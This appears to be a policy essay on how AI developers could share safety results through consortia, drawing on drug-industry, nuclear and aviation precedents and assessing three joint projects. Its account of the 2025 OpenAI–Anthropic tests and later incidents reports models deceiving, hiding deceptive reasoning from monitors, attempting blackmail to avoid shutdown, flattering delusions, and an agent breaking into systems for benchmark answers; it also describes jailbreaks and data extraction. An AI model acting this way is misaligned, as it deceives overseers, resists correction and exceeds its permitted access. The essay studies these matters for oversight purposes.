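Drug consortia have several ways to share data without giving away secrets. One is blinding, or removing whatever identifies a compound or its owner. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) describes how eTOX sorted its data into four classes. Anyone could see public data, and all the project's participants could see non-confidential shared data. Only the owner and Lhasa Limited, which ran the database, could see confidential shared data, unless the owner signed a secrecy agreement with a researcher who wanted to use it. In-house data stayed with the company.

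A company could also share a study while hiding which molecule it was about. Of the 1,214 compounds in the April 2014 release, 477 had no chemical structure attached. Even so, getting permission was slow. According to *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology*, most companies needed approval from their heads of research and their patent departments for each structure or report, and companies disagreed about whether marketed or unreleased drugs were more sensitive. A hidden structure can also sometimes be worked out from the molecule's mass, according to research cited by Campbell and colleagues.

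These rules protect the company that contributes data, but they do little about dangerous results, because a jailbreak works just as well when nobody knows which company found it. A neutral intermediary such as Lhasa can restrict access to a dangerous result, but somebody still has to tell it who may see the result.

Federated analysis goes further by leaving the data with its owner. In March 2025 a group of drug companies began using it to improve OpenFold3, a Columbia University model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how drugs attach to them. The first data was to come from AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson, according to *AlQuraishi lab’s OpenFold3 to Be Fine-Tuned with Pharma Industry Data* (2025) by Apheris, the Berlin company that supplies the software. Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined later, as Sneha S K reported for Reuters.

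Each company trained a copy of the model on its own computers. It sent back only the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and Apheris's system combined them into one improved model. In the simplest version of this technique, the system takes an average weighted by how much data each company has. If a company with 3,000 protein structures ends up with 0.8 for one parameter and a company with 1,000 ends up with 0.4, the combined value is

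(3,000 × 0.8 + 1,000 × 0.4) / 4,000 = 0.7.

The companies then train the combined model again and repeat the process. Apheris reports that in its *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the five companies used more than 20,000 private structures without pooling them and finished in under ten weeks. Only members receive the resulting model, so drug companies also keep some joint work to themselves.

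AI developers could use federated analysis to study misuse without exchanging their users' conversations. An intermediary could send each developer the same program, which would count how often people had tried a certain kind of attack and how often it had succeeded. The developers would return only the totals, which would protect users' privacy and hide a good deal about each company's business.

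The totals could still be dangerous if they showed which attack works best. Campbell and colleagues similarly point out that in chemistry, federated learning can keep the training data secret but doesn't stop the finished model from predicting dangerous compounds. Leaving the most dangerous compounds out of the data doesn't reliably help, because a model can extrapolate to them from the rest.

Their own proposal is to add random errors to the dangerous part of a dataset before sharing it, so that models trained on it do badly there. They tested this on artificial data and on predictions of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and it reduced accuracy where they wanted it to. The drawback for safety work is that a toxicity model that is unreliable about the most toxic compounds is less useful for warning a chemist who creates one by mistake. Similarly, a blurred test of an AI model's weapons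 knowledge would be safer to share but would give the consortium a less accurate measure of the danger.

### Deciding who may see a dangerous result

A consortium could start by asking who needs a result to do something useful with it. The allocation in the table is an inference from the three kinds of hazard, and no consortium has adopted it.

| Result | Who needs the details | What the public could have |
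|---|---|---|
| A working way past a model's safeguards | Developers whose models it affects, and the intermediary | The type of failure, after the developers have fixed it |
| Questions and answers from a test of weapons knowledge | A few specialists who write and check the test | The overall score, the number of questions and how experts checked them |
| A safeguard that works well | Every developer, including small ones | Most of it, without the examples of dangerous requests |
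| A report of an agent that broke its limits | Developers of similar agents | Nearly everything, once any security hole is closed |

Security teams already use a simple system, the Traffic Light Protocol, to mark how widely a message may be shared. The sender labels a message red if only the named recipients may read it, amber if they may tell colleagues who need to know, green if it may circulate in their professional community, and clear if anyone may have it. A consortium could adopt these labels immediately, but it would also have to agree on who can overrule a sender that marks everything red.

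A joint AI safety research group should decide who can see a dangerous result before anyone has one. In December 2011, an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that two journals leave important details out of papers on bird flu, and that scientists with a good reason to see those details get them privately. No system existed for deciding who those scientists were. A World Health Organization meeting concluded in February 2012 that nobody could set one up quickly enough, and in March the board supported publishing revised versions of both papers. The journals published them that spring and summer.

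The number of people with access matters more than the number of companies. If each reader independently has a probability p of leaking a secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak among n readers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that each reader independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a result. If six companies have 50 readers each, the chance of a leak is about 95 percent. With ten readers each, it falls to 45 percent. Adding ten small companies with one reader each would then raise it only to 51 percent. So a consortium that wants to keep a result secret should limit the number of readers at each large company before it considers excluding small ones.

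### Checking a claim that outsiders can't read

Other scientists can check a drug company's claim that a qualified marker works by reading the evidence and repeating the study. It is harder to check an AI developer's claim that its model can't give useful help with a weapon, because the best evidence may be a set of questions and answers that the developer shouldn't publish. Confidentiality tools make this problem worse because they are designed to keep people from seeing the evidence.

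One answer is to publish a test of closely related knowledge. WMDP, the test of knowledge that could help with weapons, covers subjects close to the dangerous ones and leaves out questions that its makers considered too sensitive. Anyone can therefore run the test and check a company's score. However, a model might do badly on these questions and still know something dangerous, or do well without knowing anything dangerous.

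A company can also prove that it hasn't rewritten a secret report. It runs the report through a standard formula called a hash function, which produces a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing even one word of the report would change the string, so if the report later becomes public, readers can confirm that it is the original. This would stop a company from making its old results look better after an accident, but it wouldn't show that the results were right.

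An independent examiner has to read the evidence and report a conclusion. The examiner should say how long it tested the model, what access it had, and whether its own experts disagreed. The company should be able to remove dangerous details from the public report but not change the conclusion. Two examiners working separately would be better, though another organisation would then know the dangerous details.

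### Channels that already exist

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 is the closest thing developers have to a shared private channel. It covers information about weaknesses that could undermine a model's safety or security, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The information goes to the member companies that signed the agreement. A developer outside the Forum has no right to a warning, even if its model has the same weakness.

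The Forum hasn't published the full agreement, so outsiders don't know how often members use it, whether they have to report problems, how quickly they must report them, or what happens if they don't. The members' caution about antitrust law probably limits what they discuss.

This leaves the agreement hard to judge, because an industry body would make the same announcement whether it was serious about safety or just wanted good publicity. The Forum could settle much of the doubt without revealing anything dangerous by publishing, each year, how many reports of each kind it received, how many companies contributed, and how long members took to fix the problems they learned about.

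Developers can also give government institutes, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, access to a model, and the institutes privately report what they find. In 2025 the US center found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them with another technique to take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and later described them in general terms. The UK institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

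Governments can also contribute knowledge that no company should have. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, built a filter to recognise conversations about developing such weapons. The agency couldn't reveal secret information, and Anthropic didn't want to hand over its users' conversations. So the agency supplied a list of warning signs, and Anthropic used it to write hundreds of artificial conversations to test the filter. The filter caught about 95 percent of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic said it would share the approach with other members of the Forum. Outsiders can't fully check the filter without the list, but two organisations with different interests have examined it.

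An institute's tests would help a consortium more if the institute could warn other developers about a flaw it found in one company's model. The company would have to agree to this in advance, perhaps on condition that the institute doesn't say whose model had the flaw. Developers in other countries may be less willing to take part because they have reason to fear that the institute would tell its own country's intelligence services about weaknesses in their models.

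The keeper of a central store of dangerous AI findings could use them, or someone could steal them. Both have happened with ordinary software. The US National Security Agency knew about a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and used it for spying instead of telling the company. Somebody stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, criminals used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which disabled more than 200,000 computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations hadn't installed it. To reduce these risks, the intermediary should delete working attacks once the affected developers have fixed the weakness and confirmed that the fix works.

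### Telling those who can fix a flaw first

Software researchers have a well-established compromise between secrecy and publication, called coordinated disclosure. Somebody who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and sets a date for publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days. Without a deadline, the maker could keep the flaw secret forever and would have less reason to fix it.

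AI researchers have also reported a flaw to the company affected before publishing it. In 2023, a team that included researchers from Google DeepMind found that a simple request could make ChatGPT reveal pieces of its training text, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. This helped OpenAI protect its users, even though some of the researchers worked for a direct competitor and no consortium had arranged the disclosure.

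The method fits AI less well when a flaw can't be properly repaired. A developer can block a particular prompt, but a slightly different one may still work, so publishing after 90 days could let people exploit the flaw again. This risk is greater for models people have already downloaded. In such cases, the finder might publish a general description of the weakness on time but keep the working examples private for longer.

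One flaw can also affect many companies. In 2023, a team led by Carnegie Mellon University researchers showed that strings of characters designed to get past the safeguards of freely downloadable models often also worked on ChatGPT and other companies' chatbots. The team warned several developers before publishing. A consortium could make such warnings routine by keeping a list of contacts at every developer, including nonmembers.

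The alternative is to warn some companies before others. In June 2017 Google researchers privately warned Intel, AMD and Arm about flaws, later named Spectre and Meltdown, that affected most modern computer chips. Large cloud companies had months to prepare, but many smaller ones learned of the flaws when the news came out in January 2018 and had to share advice with one another in a hurry. Intel hadn't told the US government's computer emergency team before then either. The secrecy probably protected most people while the repairs were under way, but it also gave big companies an advantage over small ones with the same problem.

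### What staff may tell an outside evaluator

A restricted channel depends on employees knowing what they are allowed to say. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

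The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with the outside evaluator METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

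The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company needs rules on sensitive information, and an employee could break them while talking to a legitimate evaluator. But if Korbak's account is accurate, a researcher whose work included talking to METR and his employer had different understandings of how he was allowed to do it. Other employees may respond by telling evaluators as little as possible, whatever the company intended.

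The law may not protect employees who talk to a private evaluator. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to colleagues with the power to act, but it doesn't list private evaluators. A consortium could use its founding agreement to fill some of this gap, as the PSTC's lawyers did when they settled what a company's scientists could tell their rivals. The agreement could list the subjects that staff may discuss with the evaluator without asking permission and name someone outside the company to settle doubtful cases within a day or two. A company that believed an employee had disclosed too much would have to take the complaint to that person before punishing the employee.

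### What secrecy costs

Secrecy causes problems even when everyone acts honestly. A handful of approved specialists may share the same assumptions, and their work can look convincing mainly because nobody else has tried to repeat it. Academics lose access to the results, students can't learn from tests they aren't allowed to see, and young researchers can't build careers on work that can't be published.

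Small companies may lose the most when consortium members withhold information. A start-up that doesn't know how the large developers prevent a certain kind of misuse has to work it out alone or sell a less safe product. If customers then choose the large companies because their products are safer, withholding the information for safety has also protected the members' sales. The consortium could reduce this problem by giving vetted outsiders the same access as members. It could also offer a service that runs a restricted test on anybody's model and returns the result without revealing the questions.

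Keeping a result secret may also delay others only briefly. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to produce misleading text. Two graduate students built and released a similar model that August. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may still have been reasonable, since nobody knew in February what would happen, but it shows that a restriction needs a review date.

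The hardest problem to control is that companies can use danger as an excuse for secrecy. A company that doesn't want customers to know how often its safeguards fail can call the figures an information hazard, and it will sometimes be partly right. Bostrom observed that rules restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have good reason to be sceptical when insiders insist on secrecy. He also thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of sharing are much greater.

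A consortium should probably publish results by default and require a member to justify each exception. The member would say which detail is dangerous and who could use it, and a panel with no stake in the company would decide whether to withhold it. The panel should normally still publish the failure rate, because publishing it would embarrass the company far more than it would help an attacker. It should also publish how many requests for secrecy each member made and how many the panel refused.

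## Applying the tests to three joint AI safety projects

How much secrecy AI developers need, like most of the other difficulties, depends on what they do together. Three possible projects show this. In the first, developers test each other's models for deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In the second, they pool reports of incidents and near misses. In the third, they develop a training method that makes models more honest. Each project is tested against the six conditions in order, up to the first one it fails. The designs and verdicts are inferences, since nobody seems to have run any of the three as a standing consortium.

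### The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

Developers have tried the first project once. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own four models.

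TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported that each company gave the other access to versions of its models with fewer safeguards. Otherwise, OpenAI used the public interface through which any software company can buy access to Claude. This is roughly the access a favoured customer would have, and much less than a developer's own staff have.

OpenAI (2025) divided its tests into four groups. The first measured whether a model obeys its operator when a user tries to talk it out of doing so. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all did so every time.

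The second group tried to get past the models' safety training with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff then read many of the supposed failures and concluded that most of the gap came from errors by the program that graded the answers. For example, when a landlord asked how to hide a dislike of babies and old people from prospective tenants, Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria that apply to everybody, and the program graded this as a failure. The Claude models did have a real vulnerability to questions in the past tense, such as how people used to promote racism.

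The third group measured how often models make up facts. OpenAI also found that o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers about real people as the Claude models did, but made up more facts. None of the models could search the web, and OpenAI noted that they do very well on these questions when they can.

To test for deception, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios it had designed with Apollo Research, 100 times each. In one, the model faced an impossible programming task and could falsely report that it had finished. In another, it had to promise a supervisor not to use a powerful tool, then found that using it would give a much better result. Sonnet 4 and o3 deceived least, while Opus 4 and o4-mini deceived more, so neither company's models did clearly better. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this in its reasoning. Opus 4 tended to avoid words that suggested lying even when it then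 deceived, which would make it harder to monitor.

Anthropic relied more on AI testers. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. Another agent ran 50 longer investigations of each model, each lasting about 100 turns. The researchers also wrote scenarios by hand in which a model could blackmail someone, leak documents or deny a patient medical care.

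In these tests o3 behaved better than Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users make drugs or biological weapons or plan terrorist attacks, often with little persuasion. Every model would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave it a strong enough reason and an easy opportunity. Some models came to endorse simulated users' delusions. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most, usually after resisting at first. Anthropic was not very worried about sabotage or loss of control, but had some concern about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

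Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. OpenAI had designed most of its deception scenarios to expose deception by its own smaller reasoning models. Anthropic used Claude to score and summarise the conversations, which may have introduced bias. It also presented many tasks in a format that didn't suit OpenAI's reasoning models, and some of Anthropic's tests needed a feature that OpenAI doesn't offer outsiders.

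The exercise left out a good deal. Only Anthropic examined sycophancy systematically, because it wasn't one of OpenAI's four groups of evaluations. Google and the other developers took no part. Neither company tested an unreleased model, and OpenAI had already begun replacing its tested models with GPT-5 by the time the reports came out.

It isn't clear whether the companies have repeated the exchange. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, told TechCrunch that he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access to Claude. But soon after the tests, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team, which it accused of breaking its ban on using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the two events were unrelated.

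A government institute has since gone further than either rival did by testing an unreleased model. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as assistants inside an AI company. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were already on sale. The fourth model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic hadn't yet released. Anthropic let the institute read everything its models wrote while reasoning, but the institute had no such access for GPT-5. An outside tester can therefore examine a model before its release, though it may not get equal access to every company's models.

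### What is known of the cooperation in September 2026

Google joined the other two companies in 2026, but apparently to plan standards rather than repeat the tests. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Like Altman, he saw no need for an antitrust waiver, and he compared the arrangement to safety cooperation among airlines, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reports that the talks began before Amodei's essay of 12 September, so the essay didn't start them.

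The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed in July an American body, paid for mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) connects this proposal with the talks that led to the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, among the possible leaders the planners have discussed, and Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, among the possible scientific advisers. The planners hadn't yet approached everyone on the list.

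Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading companies' plans "a cartel by another name". 李 also reported a different doubt from a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, that companies and politicians sometimes set up a new organisation mainly to answer public worry. The available reports don't mention a shared experiment or any results. For now, the cooperation is evidence that the three companies will talk, but the 2025 exchange better indicates what they will do.

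### A standing version of the exchange

A permanent exchange would have to include unreleased models, because developers can still change these easily. Rivals will be reluctant to show each other such models, but each member could write tests for a neutral intermediary to run.

The founding members could be Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and any other developer that accepts the same terms could join. Each would gain from tests written by people who don't share its habits. OpenAI found that some of Anthropic's scenarios, including ones about whistleblowing and spirituality, dealt with topics outside its usual priorities. The members would share tests and descriptions of failures but keep their remedies private, because those are closer to the product. The intermediary would report to a model's owner two weeks before release and publish the main results within a month after it. It would have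 the same access to every model, including the model's written reasoning, so that no company could look safer by revealing less.

The project is weak on the first condition, that someone requires or rewards the evidence. The European code of practice calls for outside evaluators in many cases. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that Australia's government proposed in November 2026 to require outside evaluation of frontier models. Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) adds that the country's new regulator could punish companies. But a developer could satisfy either the European code or the Australian proposal by hiring a private evaluator. Goodwill and useful publicity were enough for a single trial in 2025, but they may not survive a year in which one member keeps getting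 bad results.

### What joining would be worth

The second condition, that members gain more than they lose, can be checked partly by arithmetic. In a hypothetical example, four developers want the same deception test. Each could build and run it alone for $3 million, or the four could do it together for $5 million, which is $1.25 million each. A member saves $1.75 million by joining, so it gains overall only if it loses less than that from what its rivals learn.

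This assumes that all four would otherwise have run the test alone. Another developer might think that the results are worth only $1 million to it and that rivals' learning will cost it $500,000. It would lose $2 million by testing alone. It would lose $750,000 by joining, because its $1.25 million share and the $500,000 cost exceed the $1 million benefit by that amount. Without outside pressure, it will do neither.

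If the law requires a developer to run the test, it can no longer do nothing, and joining is the cheaper way to comply. A fine for lacking the test also works if the developer expects to lose more than $750,000 by ignoring the rule. A $1 million fine is therefore enough only if the developer thinks the chance of having to pay it is above 75 percent.

However, neither the duty nor the fine changes the $1.75 million limit. A developer that is far ahead and expects to lose $2 million by revealing its methods will obey the law by testing alone. The others could keep it in the group by cutting its fee to just under $1 million. They would then pay about $1.33 million each, still much less than $3 million. A regulator could also help by accepting the shared test without further argument, because a company that tested alone would also have to pay to defend its own method.

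Real companies can't put such exact figures on what rivals learn. In this project, developers should lose fairly little from what rivals learn if the intermediary keeps unreleased results private and members agree not to use anyone's scores in advertising. The second condition therefore probably holds for most developers, and the rest may join if the fee is lower.

The third condition, legality, is easier to meet because joint testing carries little antitrust risk as long as each company decides alone whether to delay a model. The fourth also holds, because a rival can learn very little from a sycophancy score about how to build a better model. The answers a tester collects are more valuable, since a competitor could train on them. Anthropic's quarrel with the other OpenAI team suggests that this is a real concern. The intermediary should keep the transcripts and delete them after an agreed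 time.

The hardest condition for this project is the fifth, that results stay valid long enough to use. Testing before release helps, but the members would also need expiry dates, a supply of new tests, and checks on whether models recognise the tests. Holding back successful jailbreaks until the model's owner has dealt with them should satisfy the sixth condition. Most findings about sycophancy don't need to be held back, because flattering users is already a well-known technique. The project can go ahead under these rules, but it could easily lapse after a round or two without the backing of a regulator or major customer.

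### What nuclear operators and airlines learned about near misses

Lehane's comparison with airlines suits the second project better. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its way into Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the pilots at TWA.

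Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Crews report to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and NASA removes their names. Pilots have a selfish reason to admit mistakes, because the regulator generally waives the penalty for someone who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

Nuclear power is a closer match for AI because it has fewer operators. The accident at Three Mile Island also followed a near miss. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the control room staff, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. They realised what was wrong in time. The control room staff at Three Mile Island hadn't heard about the incident when they made the same mistake in March 1979.

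The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Its members include every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States, and they send it reports of significant events. INPO's staff look for causes that could recur elsewhere and send out warnings, the most serious of which include recommendations. Inspectors visit each plant roughly every two years and check whether it has followed the recommendations. INPO also grades the plants from 1 to 5 and discusses the grades in front of the companies' chief executives. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

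The results look good. American reactors produced less than 60 percent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. Not all of this improvement is due to INPO, because the government also tightened its rules after 1979 and the operators gained experience. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost through the reactor's lid, although INPO's inspectors had been visiting the plant for years.

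INPO's influence also depended on the government's power to close plants. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes how INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's directors that the company's management was to blame, and the top executives soon left.

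Members talk to INPO frankly partly because the public can't read its reports. A campaign group sued for some reports that INPO had given the Commission in confidence. In 1992 an appeals court let the Commission withhold them, reasoning that companies might otherwise stop providing such information. But the confidentiality also means that outsiders have to take much of INPO's work on trust.

### A pooled record of AI incidents

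AI developers already have incidents to put in such a record. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian service that reports health insurance statistics, and White describes Australia's proposed rules as a response. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), an OpenAI model was trying to get the answers to a benchmark in the Hugging Face break-in. Common Dreams reported that OpenAI released preliminary findings in July to help other organisations defend themselves. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI still had no formal policy in September on when to report serious incidents publicly, but said it was working on one.

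The record should have a wider membership than model testing, including companies that host models or run many agents, because they may suffer the damage or notice it first. Only members that contribute reports could read them. The record would cover near misses, including any during internal tests, and every member would fill in the same short form. Members would send a short warning within 72 hours, to match New York's deadline, and a fuller account within two months. Those who could fix a weakness would see the details first. The public would get yearly totals, and most of each account once the danger had passed.

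The first condition partly holds. Australia plans to join California and New York in requiring incident reports. A company that has to write a report for a government can send much of it to the record with little extra work. But these laws mostly cover serious events, so members would have to agree to report near misses.

They have good reason to agree. Suppose that one kind of near miss happens at random, on average once every two years at each of five companies. In a given year, one company has a 39 percent chance of seeing it, while the chance that at least one of the five will see it is 92 percent. But a company may fear that a frank report will be used in a lawsuit or a rival's sales pitch. The members can ban the use of reports in sales pitches themselves. Keeping reports out of lawsuits would require a law, which should protect only the report, so that a victim could still sue over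 the harm. Even without such a law, the second condition probably holds for short factual reports.

Antitrust law is a minor obstacle if the form has no fields for prices or launch dates, and an account of an agent escaping its limits does little to help a competitor improve its product. The fifth condition is harder to meet than in nuclear power, where a reactor runs for decades and an old warning may still apply. A developer may fix one AI weakness within days, but the pattern behind it, such as an agent cheating on a test by breaking into another computer, can recur in later models. The intermediary should therefore index incidents by cause and ask members to check new models against the old cases.

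To satisfy the sixth condition, the intermediary would delay publishing details that an attacker could use. The members would also need someone to check that they weren't using this rule to hide embarrassing information. Anthropic tried one such check when it gave METR the complete version of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the company's argument and the material it removed from the public version. A reviewer of the incident record could also read the complete reports and publish an opinion on whether the cuts were justified.

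The incident record is the most promising of the three projects. Its main weakness is that no one can be sure a member has reported everything. INPO can check its members by sending inspectors into their power stations. A similar check on AI developers would require an auditor with the right to search their internal logs.

### A joint training method for honesty

The obvious members for the third project are the frontier developers, since they have the models and the experience. They would share a training recipe, the examples that go with it and the results of failed experiments. Members would get the method as soon as it worked and everyone else would get it six months later, which would give the members some return on their money. Each company would apply the method to its own models, so none would have to hand over its private training data.

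Customers reward honesty. A law firm, for example, doesn't want a model that invents court cases. The project therefore arguably meets the first condition. But much of the reward goes to the company whose model is more honest than its competitors' models, and that part disappears when all the companies use the same method.

It then fails the second condition. A developer with its own good method would be giving rivals part of its product, and a modest saving on research is unlikely to make up for that. A lower fee won't help if the loss is greater than the whole cost of the project. Developers that were equally far behind might still gain by working together, but their group would lack the company that could teach them the most.

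The PSTC's example is least helpful here, because the consortium leaves remedies to each company. Its members also have a fairly clear standard, since a pathologist can see whether a kidney is injured, while AI developers have no equally clear standard for honesty. Most people would prefer a refusal to a made-up answer, but a model that refuses most questions isn't much use, and the 2025 results suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic balanced these two concerns differently.

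Developers also differ on wider questions of how models should behave. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme and at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, and so did some models from the same company. Members of a joint project would need to settle some of these choices before developing a shared training method.

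The members could still rerun published honesty methods on their own models, but that would be a different project and would need a new assessment against all the conditions.

### Signs that a venture is failing

A venture can pass all six conditions on paper and still achieve little. Four warning signs would be fairly easy to notice.

- Its members test only released models. This was reasonable for a first trial in 2025, but a group that still does it after two years is mostly describing products that the public already uses.
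- No member ever delays, restricts or retrains a model because of a result. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5 after Anthropic's tests, but said that the problems Anthropic found generally matched work it was already doing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the exchange changed anything. Members should record each decision that a shared result altered.
- A company has a fix and waits for the others to approve it. The American carmakers' agreement on pollution controls allegedly worked this way. Any member should be free to use a fix the same day.
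- Outsiders can't tell what the members found. The 2025 exchange did well on this, since both companies published their methods, examples and unflattering results. The public still knows almost nothing about what the three companies have done together since the summer of 2026.

One sign alone may have an innocent explanation. If no release was changed for a year, the models may have been safe. But when the results are also secret, outsiders cannot check.

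The table gives the design of each project and its result on each condition.

| | Testing each other's models | Pooled incident record | Joint training method for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then any developer that accepts the same terms | Developers, hosts and large users of agents | Frontier developers |
| Scope | Tests and failures, without remedies | Incidents and near misses | Recipe, examples and failed experiments |
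| Timing | Results two weeks before release, published within a month after it | Warning in 72 hours, full account in two months | Members at once, everyone else after six months |
| Access | Intermediary runs the tests, with equal access to all models | Details first to those who can fix the problem | Members only at first |
| 1. Someone requires or rewards it | Weakly | Partly, for serious incidents | Weakly, through customers |
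| 2. Members gain more than they lose | Probably, with a lower fee for a leader | Probably, with a ban on use in sales | No, for a developer with a good method |
| 3. The law allows it | Yes, if each company decides alone on releases | Yes, without prices or launch dates | Not reached |
| 4. It helps safety more than rivals' products | Yes, if nobody trains on the answers | Yes | Not reached |
| 5. Results last long enough | Only with early testing and regular replacement | Yes for causes, less so for particular flaws | Not reached |
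| 6. Sharing does little harm | Yes, after a delay for working jailbreaks | Yes, after a delay for attack details | Not reached |
| Verdict | Workable, but needs a regulator or customer to last | Most promising, if an auditor can check the logs | Fails as designed |
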